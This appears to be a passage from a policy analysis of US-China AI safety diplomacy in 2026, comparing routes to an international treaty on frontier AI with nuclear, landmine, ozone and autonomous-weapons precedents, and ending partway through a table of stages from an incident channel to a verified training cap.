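On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go beyond a warning line, because it concerns what developers do before anything goes wrong. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

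Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI and repeated his phrase about human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Trump used the APEC meeting to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

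Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If China confirms that description, the agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

However, Bessent described the agreement in very different ways during the same interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions", then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a defensive gun fires at an incoming missile. The last would probably let the gun fire automatically,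 and would also let an autonomous drone choose targets once a general had approved the operation. A treaty drafter would have to pick one version, and both countries' armed forces would have strong views about which.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The military rule is the only one that Bessent spelled out on CNBC. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, he did not mention a November session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods, or progress on the channel, so those remarks do not show whether officials had settled any of the matters he had raised ten days earlier.

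### Chips

China has asked for looser export controls on chips more consistently than for anything else in this area, and Roytburg lists this among Xi's main requests in Washington. The American side kept the controls out of the New York talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened them. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. As Bessent described the rules, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, which is in the company's second tier and required a licence.

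There is a good case for keeping AI safety talks separate from chip controls, as Gorbachev's insistence on tying everything to missile defence at Reykjavik showed. If China had refused to accept a warning line without access to chips, there would probably be no warning line. American officials can also argue that the controls are themselves a safety measure, because they keep the most capable systems away from a rival they do not trust.

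But the separation will be much harder to keep if the talks turn to limits. A cap on the computing power used for training is a rule about chips, and China would be unlikely to open its data centres to inspection while the United States was trying to deny it those chips. Washington would need to offer something in return, and nothing else it controls is as valuable to Beijing as access to chips. Bessent could not make that offer alone, because the Commerce Department administers the export controls and he had said publicly that his department's views differed from those of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

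Waiting may also make access to American chips a smaller concession, if Chinese manufacturers catch up sooner than Bessent expects. He told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". An administration that believes his estimate has little reason to hurry.

### Which conditions were present

The September talks took place at a promising moment, judged by Kingdon's three streams. The summer's break-ins and the warnings from industry had made officials feel they should deal with AI accidents. A proposal for a notification channel was ready, and the two presidents were on good terms and had a fixed date to meet. The result came quickly. Bessent proposed the channel on a Sunday, and by the following Saturday both governments had listed it among their results.

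No proposal for limiting frontier AI was in a comparable state, and the American president opposed such limits. The meetings were an opportunity to agree on a warning line and perhaps a statement about weapons.

Zartman's test gives a less encouraging result. In 2026 each side could find reasons to think that time favoured it, rather than feeling stuck in a painful deadlock. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were years behind and called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to a July summary in Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators held that Washington wanted AI on the September agenda because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. Commentators do not speak for Xi, but their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that both countries are stuck.

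The second half of Zartman's test, a belief that the other side is willing to look for a settlement, was at least partly met. Both governments kept meeting and kept AI on the agenda, even when new chip restrictions came in the week of a summit. But much of this depends on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), an assurance that holds only while both leaders remain in power.

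The companies' slowdowns are the easiest sign to misread. Neither government made them, and the American government disagreed with the reasoning behind them, although they resemble the first sacrifice that often comes before a bargain. They could become evidence of an opportunity for an agreement if Washington offered to make them binding in exchange for Chinese restraint, which it had not done by early December.

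### First step or empty gesture

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the favourable case in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The argument is that officials who have already spoken to one another will handle an emergency better than strangers, even if their earlier conversations settled nothing. Some of the experts Wu consulted also valued the working groups that the September summit made possible, because such groups could keep disputes from escalating. Diao Daming, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, went further in 总台环球资讯广播's state radio report *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), where he predicted that the dialogue would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership. This was a large claim, since nobody had published the meeting's agenda.

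Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very hard for them to take aggressive action together because both have proclaimed the value of AI for global competition. In Shenzhen the consultant George Chen told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade, where results come more easily and could build trust. After the meeting, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the détente itself.

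The doubters have the stronger case on limits, since three summits did not bring the two governments any closer to agreeing on one. It is too early to judge the results on communication, but the 1963 hotline, which was working 71 days after negotiators signed the memorandum for it, suggests a standard. The AI channel reached 71 days on 5 December, counting from the White House announcement, and in mid-November EconoTimes still found no public information about its staffing. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teletype line can carry any message and nobody had to define an incident before installing it, but choosing the people who will answer is no harder now than it was in 1963.

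In Miami the two presidents could name those people and publish a definition of a reportable incident without conceding anything on chips or limits. The September agreement would then begin to look like a first step. If they don't, the next pressure on the channel will probably come from trade, because the same officials negotiated the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

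## Which states negotiate first

The talks between Trump and Xi leave out about 190 governments, all of which would be affected by what the two powers agreed or failed to agree. These governments can wait for the United States and China to act, write their own treaty, or work through the United Nations. Since July 2026 they have also been able to join an AI organisation that China founded. The routes differ in who convenes the talks, who can block them and how other states join later.

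| Route | Who convenes | Who can block | How others join | Speed so far | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China first | The two governments | Either of them | They sign a text they did little to write | Nuclear non-proliferation: ten months from matching drafts to signature, after years of argument | The rivals never produce a draft, or others reject an unequal bargain |
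| Willing coalition | One or a few committed states | No single state, if the rules allow voting | They sign, or accede later | Landmines: 14 months from invitation to signature. Cluster munitions: 22 months | The great powers stay out |
| Universal process | A UN body or treaty conference | Any member under consensus, none alone in a General Assembly vote | Most already belong | Autonomous weapons: 13 years without a mandate for a binding treaty | Delay and vague texts |
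| China's AI organisation | China | China has not announced the voting rules | They sign its founding agreement | Just under a year from proposal to signature | The United States and its allies stay out |

### The two leading powers first

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. It is the obvious model for a treaty that two rivals write and other states then join, although the idea for the treaty came from Ireland, a small neutral country, which raised it at the UN General Assembly in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward competing drafts only in 1965. They disagreed over American plans for a NATO nuclear force in which West Germany would have had a share. After Washington dropped those plans, the two governments settled the main clauses in private. On 24 August 1967 they presented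 identical texts to the disarmament committee in Geneva, which they jointly chaired.

Both texts left the article on inspections blank. Euratom, the nuclear agency of six Western European states, already inspected its members' plants, and the members did not want international inspectors to replace it. The superpowers completed the article in January 1968 with wording that let states negotiate inspection agreements as a group.

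The states without nuclear weapons complained that the August draft placed almost all the obligations on them and very few on the nuclear powers. They wanted a right to civil nuclear technology and help in getting it. They also wanted the nuclear powers to accept a duty to disarm, which the draft mentioned only in its preamble. Italy and others objected to giving up nuclear weapons permanently, and several governments asked for protection against nuclear attack.

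They got part of each. The final treaty promises cooperation on civil nuclear energy and obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", but it sets no date. It was to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it, and members could review it every five years. On protection, the nuclear powers offered only a Security Council resolution outside the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and governments began signing on 1 July. The treaty entered into force in March 1970.

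Either superpower could have stopped the NPT. Other states could only ask for changes or stay out, and some of the most important stayed out. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

If the United States and China wrote an AI treaty in the same way, other governments would probably make similar demands: access to models and chips, real limits on the two drafters, and an expiry date. The drafters would find real limits much harder to accept than the superpowers did. The NPT let its drafters keep their arsenals, and the world's stockpile of warheads kept growing until 1986. A limit on frontier AI would fall mainly on the two countries that wrote it, so the ten months of 1967–68 are a poor guide to how long they would need. The NPT is a closer precedent for a deal in which both powers keep the most capable systems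 and stop everyone else from building them. Pakistan's warning to the Security Council that safety measures must not deny countries technology would apply to such a deal.

Washington and Beijing would also need a draft, and by early December 2026 neither had proposed one on limits.

### Coalitions with a deadline

The two best-known coalition treaties began after consensus failed in the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary weapons. Any member of the CCW can block a decision by objecting. In May 1996, its members ended long talks on landmines with rules that fell far short of a ban. That October, Canada hosted fifty governments that wanted to go further. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to Ottawa to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. He had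 warned hardly anyone, and the governments had not agreed on a text.

Austria supplied a draft, which governments discussed at a series of meetings over the next few months. Only governments that had endorsed the goal of a ban could take part fully in the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997, and they could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States arrived late and asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay. The other delegations refused, and the Americans lacked the power they would have had in the CCW to block the text.

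Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In February 2007, three months after the CCW's members had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Delegates finished the text in Dublin in May 2008. The United States was absent but influenced the treaty through its allies, several of which insisted on a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons.

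Accounts of these treaties often give different numbers of signatories because some count only the states that signed at the opening ceremony. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the landmine treaty in December 1997. The UN's treaty record lists 133, because states could sign until the treaty entered into force in March 1999. For the cluster munitions treaty, 94 states signed at the ceremony and the record lists 108. States that join after signing closes do so by accession, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. More than 160 states have joined the landmine treaty and more than 110 the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither.

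Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and for many years the United States hardly used or exported its own. But this restraint was fragile. In November 2024 the United States approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never given up the mines.

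### Middle powers and superintelligence

A coalition on frontier AI has begun to form, but so far it has produced only a declaration. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development. Norway has more experience of such coalitions than almost any other government. Finland recently left the landmine treaty, which suggests that members of an AI coalition may also withdraw under pressure.

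Twenty-two governments would be enough to start negotiations. Axworthy began the landmine talks with fifty, but those governments had a specific ban in mind and left Ottawa with a date for signing it. "Human control" is less specific. The United States and China also use the phrase, and a government can endorse it without changing any law.

Aguirre responded by asking each country to act on its own territory. He wants governments to license AI developers, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, stop work on AI that improves itself, and bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A middle power could adopt the market rule without waiting for a treaty, but acting alone, it would probably lose access to useful products and have little effect on developers in California or Hangzhou.

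Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose a coalition to solve that problem in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025). Members would renounce superintelligence, control exports of what AI developers need, and restrict imports of AI services from countries still developing it. They would tighten these trade measures step by step, up to a full embargo. In extreme cases, they would treat the development of superintelligence as a threat that justifies self-defence. The plan's supporters expect that as more countries joined, staying outside would become more harmful, until even a superpower preferred to negotiate.

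The plan gives a coalition more force than the landmine campaign had, but the countries it needs most also have the most to lose. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. All three rely on the United States for their security. Leicht, who doubts that middle powers have much leverage over the countries they hope to restrain, may therefore underrate their industrial position but is probably right to doubt their willingness to use it. The clause on self-defence is also likely to put cautious governments off joining well before it deters anyone.

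### The United Nations

The UN's main advantage is its membership. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that existing international AI initiatives leave out 118 countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies open to the whole membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together for two days a year. The Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

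Neither body can produce a treaty under its present mandate. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. They nonetheless want it to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" for governments to negotiate and carry out, with six annexes that include a common framework for testing frontier models. They argue that subjects such as climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments gathered scattered efforts into one framework. Migration is a weak example, because the UN's 2018 compact on it is not legally binding. Governments could negotiate the roadmap in the Dialogue only if the General Assembly changed its mandate. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate somewhere else.

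The two leading powers took very different positions at the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. The American delegation argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese delegation presented its country's cheap, open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. The second session is due in May 2027.

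Scientists and campaigners had hoped that governments would move faster. In September 2025, during the General Assembly's opening week, more than 200 public figures and 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach a "political agreement", not a treaty, by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to back it with robust enforcement. They gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments. In early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a list.

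At the General Assembly in September 2026, many leaders used stronger language about AI than a year earlier. The scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre says that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and that President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme. None of these speeches gave anyone a mandate to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

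### What consensus did to the autonomous weapons talks

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years before setting up a formal expert group. The United Nations recorded that in 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Leaving that question, the hardest one, for later let every government continue without giving up its position.

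A government can slow such talks through procedural disputes alone. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, reports that some states refused to confirm the rules of procedure, kept observers out, or insisted that a session be informal. In late 2025 the convention's members were struggling to find someone willing to chair its next review conference.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the November review conference open negotiations on a binding treaty. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called in 2023 for such a treaty to be completed by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

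The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its 128 member states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said the existing laws of war were enough and raised procedural objections. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia alone for blocking formal negotiations. Activists blamed both countries, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

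Which of them was more determined hardly affected the result, because one was enough. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Two-thirds of 128 is 86, so a vote under the landmine rules might well have succeeded if all 98 belong to the convention and those "open" to talks had voted yes.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. They have a point, because the group will now work on a text and Russia and the United States are still taking part. But both governments can object again in 2028.

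Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and Norway did. They could also ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, which is how the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came about. Although 122 governments voted for that treaty, the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks and none has joined, so dropping the consensus rule again produced a coalition instead of a universal agreement.

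A universal treaty on frontier AI would be even harder to agree by consensus than one on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject, and many armies could do without the kinds that campaigners most want to ban. More than two states could also use the veto, since any government could hold up a text on frontier AI to win concessions on chips or development aid.

### China's organisation

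China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment reported that he presented it with a thirteen-point action plan, which included AI safety and infrastructure. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten of the countries were African and twelve were Asian, and the others included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela.

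Membership grew quickly. On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Chinese state television. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to its published decision. Three days later, the foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members and invited others to join, Xinhua reported. Beijing wants a much larger membership, mostly from developing countries, according to a Chinese official cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

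WAICO is therefore based on a treaty, but the treaty creates an organisation and sets no announced limit on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists the treaty's aims as cooperation, global governance and "healthy, orderly development". It does not state how many members must ratify the agreement before it takes effect or how members will vote, so it is unclear whether China could block a decision or be outvoted.

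WAICO's supporters address developing countries' concerns, which Western proposals often neglect. According to a podcast from Tsinghua University in Beijing, WAICO gives these countries a stronger voice and offers them 5,000 places in AI training courses. A government with no large data centres has more immediate use for trained engineers than for a cap on training runs in other countries. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, suspects that WAICO will do more to give China a standing bloc for its positions at the UN and new openings for its AI products than to write rules. Chinese norms might then spread along with Chinese models, without being negotiated.

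Both descriptions may be accurate, since a country can want the courses and still vote with China. Members are joining for access to AI, so they have little reason to turn WAICO into a body that restricts it. The United States is also unlikely to accept limits from a Shanghai-based organisation that China founded. If the United States and China ever agreed on a text, though, WAICO could become useful, because China would already have a forum for winning other countries' support.

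### Whether a coalition can bind the states that build frontier AI

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and only a few states matter most to an AI treaty. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to UN figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, while more than 150 countries have none. If a hundred governments banned superintelligence without the United States and China, nearly all the work on it could continue.

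The landmine treaty is a weaker precedent for a ban on superintelligence than its proponents suggest. Each country that gave up mines made some land safer, regardless of what the United States did. Supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that a single developer could endanger everyone, so a treaty covering nine-tenths of the world's governments would still fail at its main purpose if it didn't cover that developer. For more local harms, such as police use of AI, a partial treaty still protects the people who live under it.

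Supporters of coalitions reply that outsiders often change their behaviour without joining, because a ban makes a weapon shameful. The landmine record gives some support to this, but only until governments felt threatened. Shame works less well on something that a country regards as a source of wealth and prestige, which landmines were not.

Trade restrictions are a stronger way to persuade reluctant countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The EU already requires foreign developers of powerful general-purpose models to meet its rules if they sell in Europe. But a rule about sales does not stop a company from training a model at home and using it internally, and it would also hurt customers who lose access to the best models.

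A coalition that included the main chip-making countries could go further and restrict the supply of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has already done this, keeping the most advanced machines from China since 2019, though at Washington's urging. Since China is already cut off from those machines, a new restriction would fall mostly on American companies and their suppliers. Chips already in data centres would keep running. For now the United States has more control over the supply of equipment than the middle powers do.

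The most persuasive reply is the more modest claim that middle powers can start a negotiation that the great powers later take over, as Ireland did with non-proliferation. Ireland couldn't compel anyone, but its proposal served an interest that Washington and Moscow came to share. Middle powers could do something similar today by writing definitions, testing inspection methods and agreeing on a draft that the United States and China could take up after a bad accident or a change of leader. This work would be slow and might come to nothing, but it would cost a government little and wouldn't depend on persuading Trump or Xi first.

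Such a coalition would have to decide when its treaty takes effect. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any forty states, so it was in force within fifteen months of signature. A similar clause for frontier AI would bind members while American and Chinese developers went on as before. If the treaty waited for both powers, either could block it, as any of 44 named states can block the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996, which is why it is still not in force. The drafters could instead have members share incident reports and test results straight away, and apply the limits on training only once the United States and China have both ratified.

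## Which commitments are agreed first

In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both told the United Nations that they wanted to rid the world of nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority could punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards.

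Either order would have left one side vulnerable. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. A better order might not have saved the talks, since Stalin was already determined to have the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one in August 1949.

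Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty would face a similar problem. The United States would have to give up some of its lead, China would have to show foreigners its data centres, and neither would want to go first. Governments can sometimes exchange concessions on the same day. Under the Iran nuclear deal, Western governments lifted sanctions on 16 January 2016, as soon as inspectors confirmed that Iran had dismantled centrifuges and shipped out uranium. Such an exchange is harder with AI, because a country that has paused for a year can't get the year back if the other side turns out to have cheated.

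### General duties before limits

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but it did not limit any chemical. Governments had tried to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States and its partners wanted to ban most aerosol uses, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. The negotiators left CFC limits out of the convention and resolved to seek a protocol on them by 1987.

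Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, just over three months after the convention did. The protocol also let the parties tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them without new ratifications, and in 1990 they replaced the halving with a phase-out.

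The Vienna Convention gave negotiators a forum, shared research and a target date for a protocol. The ozone hole and chemical companies' progress on substitutes then led governments to agree to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI with the same two steps. The convention would state common aims, set up a secretariat and a regular conference, and impose duties loose enough for rival blocs to accept. Protocols on subjects such as safety testing would follow as governments learned more. Villalobos and Maas argue that detailed rules written too early could lock in mistakes, because treaties are very hard to amend. They also want to avoid two competing treaties, one among American allies and one led by China. China's founding of WAICO has since made that split more likely.

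The Montreal Protocol was unusually quick. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force eleven and twenty-two years after the UN climate convention. The two main protocols on biodiversity took ten and twenty-one years. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who points out that states usually choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

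They propose a hybrid convention, which would contain detailed, verified obligations wherever states already agree and list the protocols still to come, perhaps with deadlines. It would also give states that comply market access or a share of AI's benefits. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste worked this way. It set precise rules on shipments and left liability to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol ten years later, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

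The hybrid needs more agreement at the start than Villalobos and Maas can show. Their list of possible common-ground prohibitions includes a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. They rely partly on General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for such a resolution without accepting a ban on products its companies want to sell.

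### A ban before the means to check it

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). Under his proposal, governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system, Roytburg reports.

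The ban would be the easiest step politically, because no government defends bioterrorism. It would also give the people designing verification a definite question to answer: whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Once governments had common tests for that, they could more easily agree on what should set off an alert.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also shows the risk of this order. It banned the weapons without any means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. Since states have already renounced biological weapons, a new ban would achieve little unless it obliged governments to control what their developers' models can do, and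 that is the part that would need verification.

The United States began its talks with China by proposing an incident notification channel, the step Amodei puts last. Two governments can open such a channel before they agree on tests, but a worldwide alert system would need common definitions first. Britain may try to supply some of these definitions. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised that when Britain chairs the G20 next year, it will seek a single set of global safety standards, which the United States opposes.

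### A pause that waits for a finding

Leaders who refuse to pause AI development now might still promise to pause it if a specified event occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty of this kind, which would have to include the United States and China.

The parties would first agree on a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Any developer training a model above it would have to let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, examine the model at agreed intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, governments would have to make the developer stop.

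Governments could start some of the groundwork at once. They could require developers to undergo audits of their security and management, cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use, and companies to report incidents. Scholefield and colleagues think incident reporting would help build public support for a treaty. They consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to verify compliance, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, and finally monitoring devices in the chips. A treaty could therefore begin with checks that don't require access to another country's buildings.

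The finding itself is hard to establish. Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing is an immature science and that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score. They quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that passes a biology test may still be little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

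The institutes would also have a conflict of interest. Each would probably test its own country's most sensitive models, because foreign testers would lack security clearance. American testers would have to declare an American model too dangerous without knowing whether Chinese testers would be as strict. The conditional treaty postpones the argument over pausing until the stakes are higher and leaves much of it to technical officials who may not be able to withstand the pressure.

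The research group Forethought proposes a pause at the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up technological development. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once a panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, decided that the explosion had begun. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources and other subjects. Countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, though the United States would probably still have the final say.

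The proposal turns a gradual change into an event that politicians can respond to. Forethought also argues that a month's delay would do the United States little harm if its lead was longer than that, and that delegates could use better AI to help them deliberate. It admits that the plan would fail if the explosion took only days or weeks. One commenter worried that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came, and thought some might concede more because they expected never to have to honour their concessions.

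A month is very little time to write even one treaty from scratch. Forethought expects governments to do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens before a constitutional convention, so the plan still depends on years of ordinary preparation. The panel would also have to exist in advance. Nobody has appointed one to interpret evidence such as Amodei's statement to the Security Council that AI already wrote most of the code at Anthropic.

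### Stages towards a halt

The most detailed sequence is in an appendix to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation, although in a later post MIRI refers to "our recommended rollout phases". It has six stages:

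1. The American and Chinese leaders jointly renounce some uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and to study verification.
2. Senior officials open secure lines. Each year the two governments tell each other in confidence about their most important systems and data centres, and they give notice of large training runs.
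3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time gained to work out how superintelligence could be safe.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice.

Each early stage prepares for the next. A government that has tracked its chips can declare them, and its declarations give the other side a list of sites where the two governments can test inspection methods.

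The stage-four agreement would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be trained with less than a tenth of the computing power used for any of those 30. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would end the American lead.

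The fourth stage is described in a single sentence, although in that stage both governments would stop their leading companies from training better models. The earlier stages might make this easier to carry out, but the governments would still have to decide to do it.

In 1946, Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. MIRI's draft agreement, however, would create an executive council, initially just the United States and China, that decides by consensus. A party would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, but the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft therefore relies heavily on each country's own intelligence services. As a last resort, it permits sabotage or military strikes. The veto probably makes the agreement easier to sign but inspections weaker.

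### From a warning line to a verified limit

The example below borrows from MIRI's stages but begins with a warning line, like the one the United States has proposed to China. It ends with a verified cap on training.

| Step | Decision | Institution | Technical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Both governments define a reportable incident and name who will answer | A duty office in each capital | Developers can detect an incident and report it within hours |
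| Shared tests | Both let their testers exchange methods, though not models | A national testing body on each side | Two laboratories get similar results from the same test |
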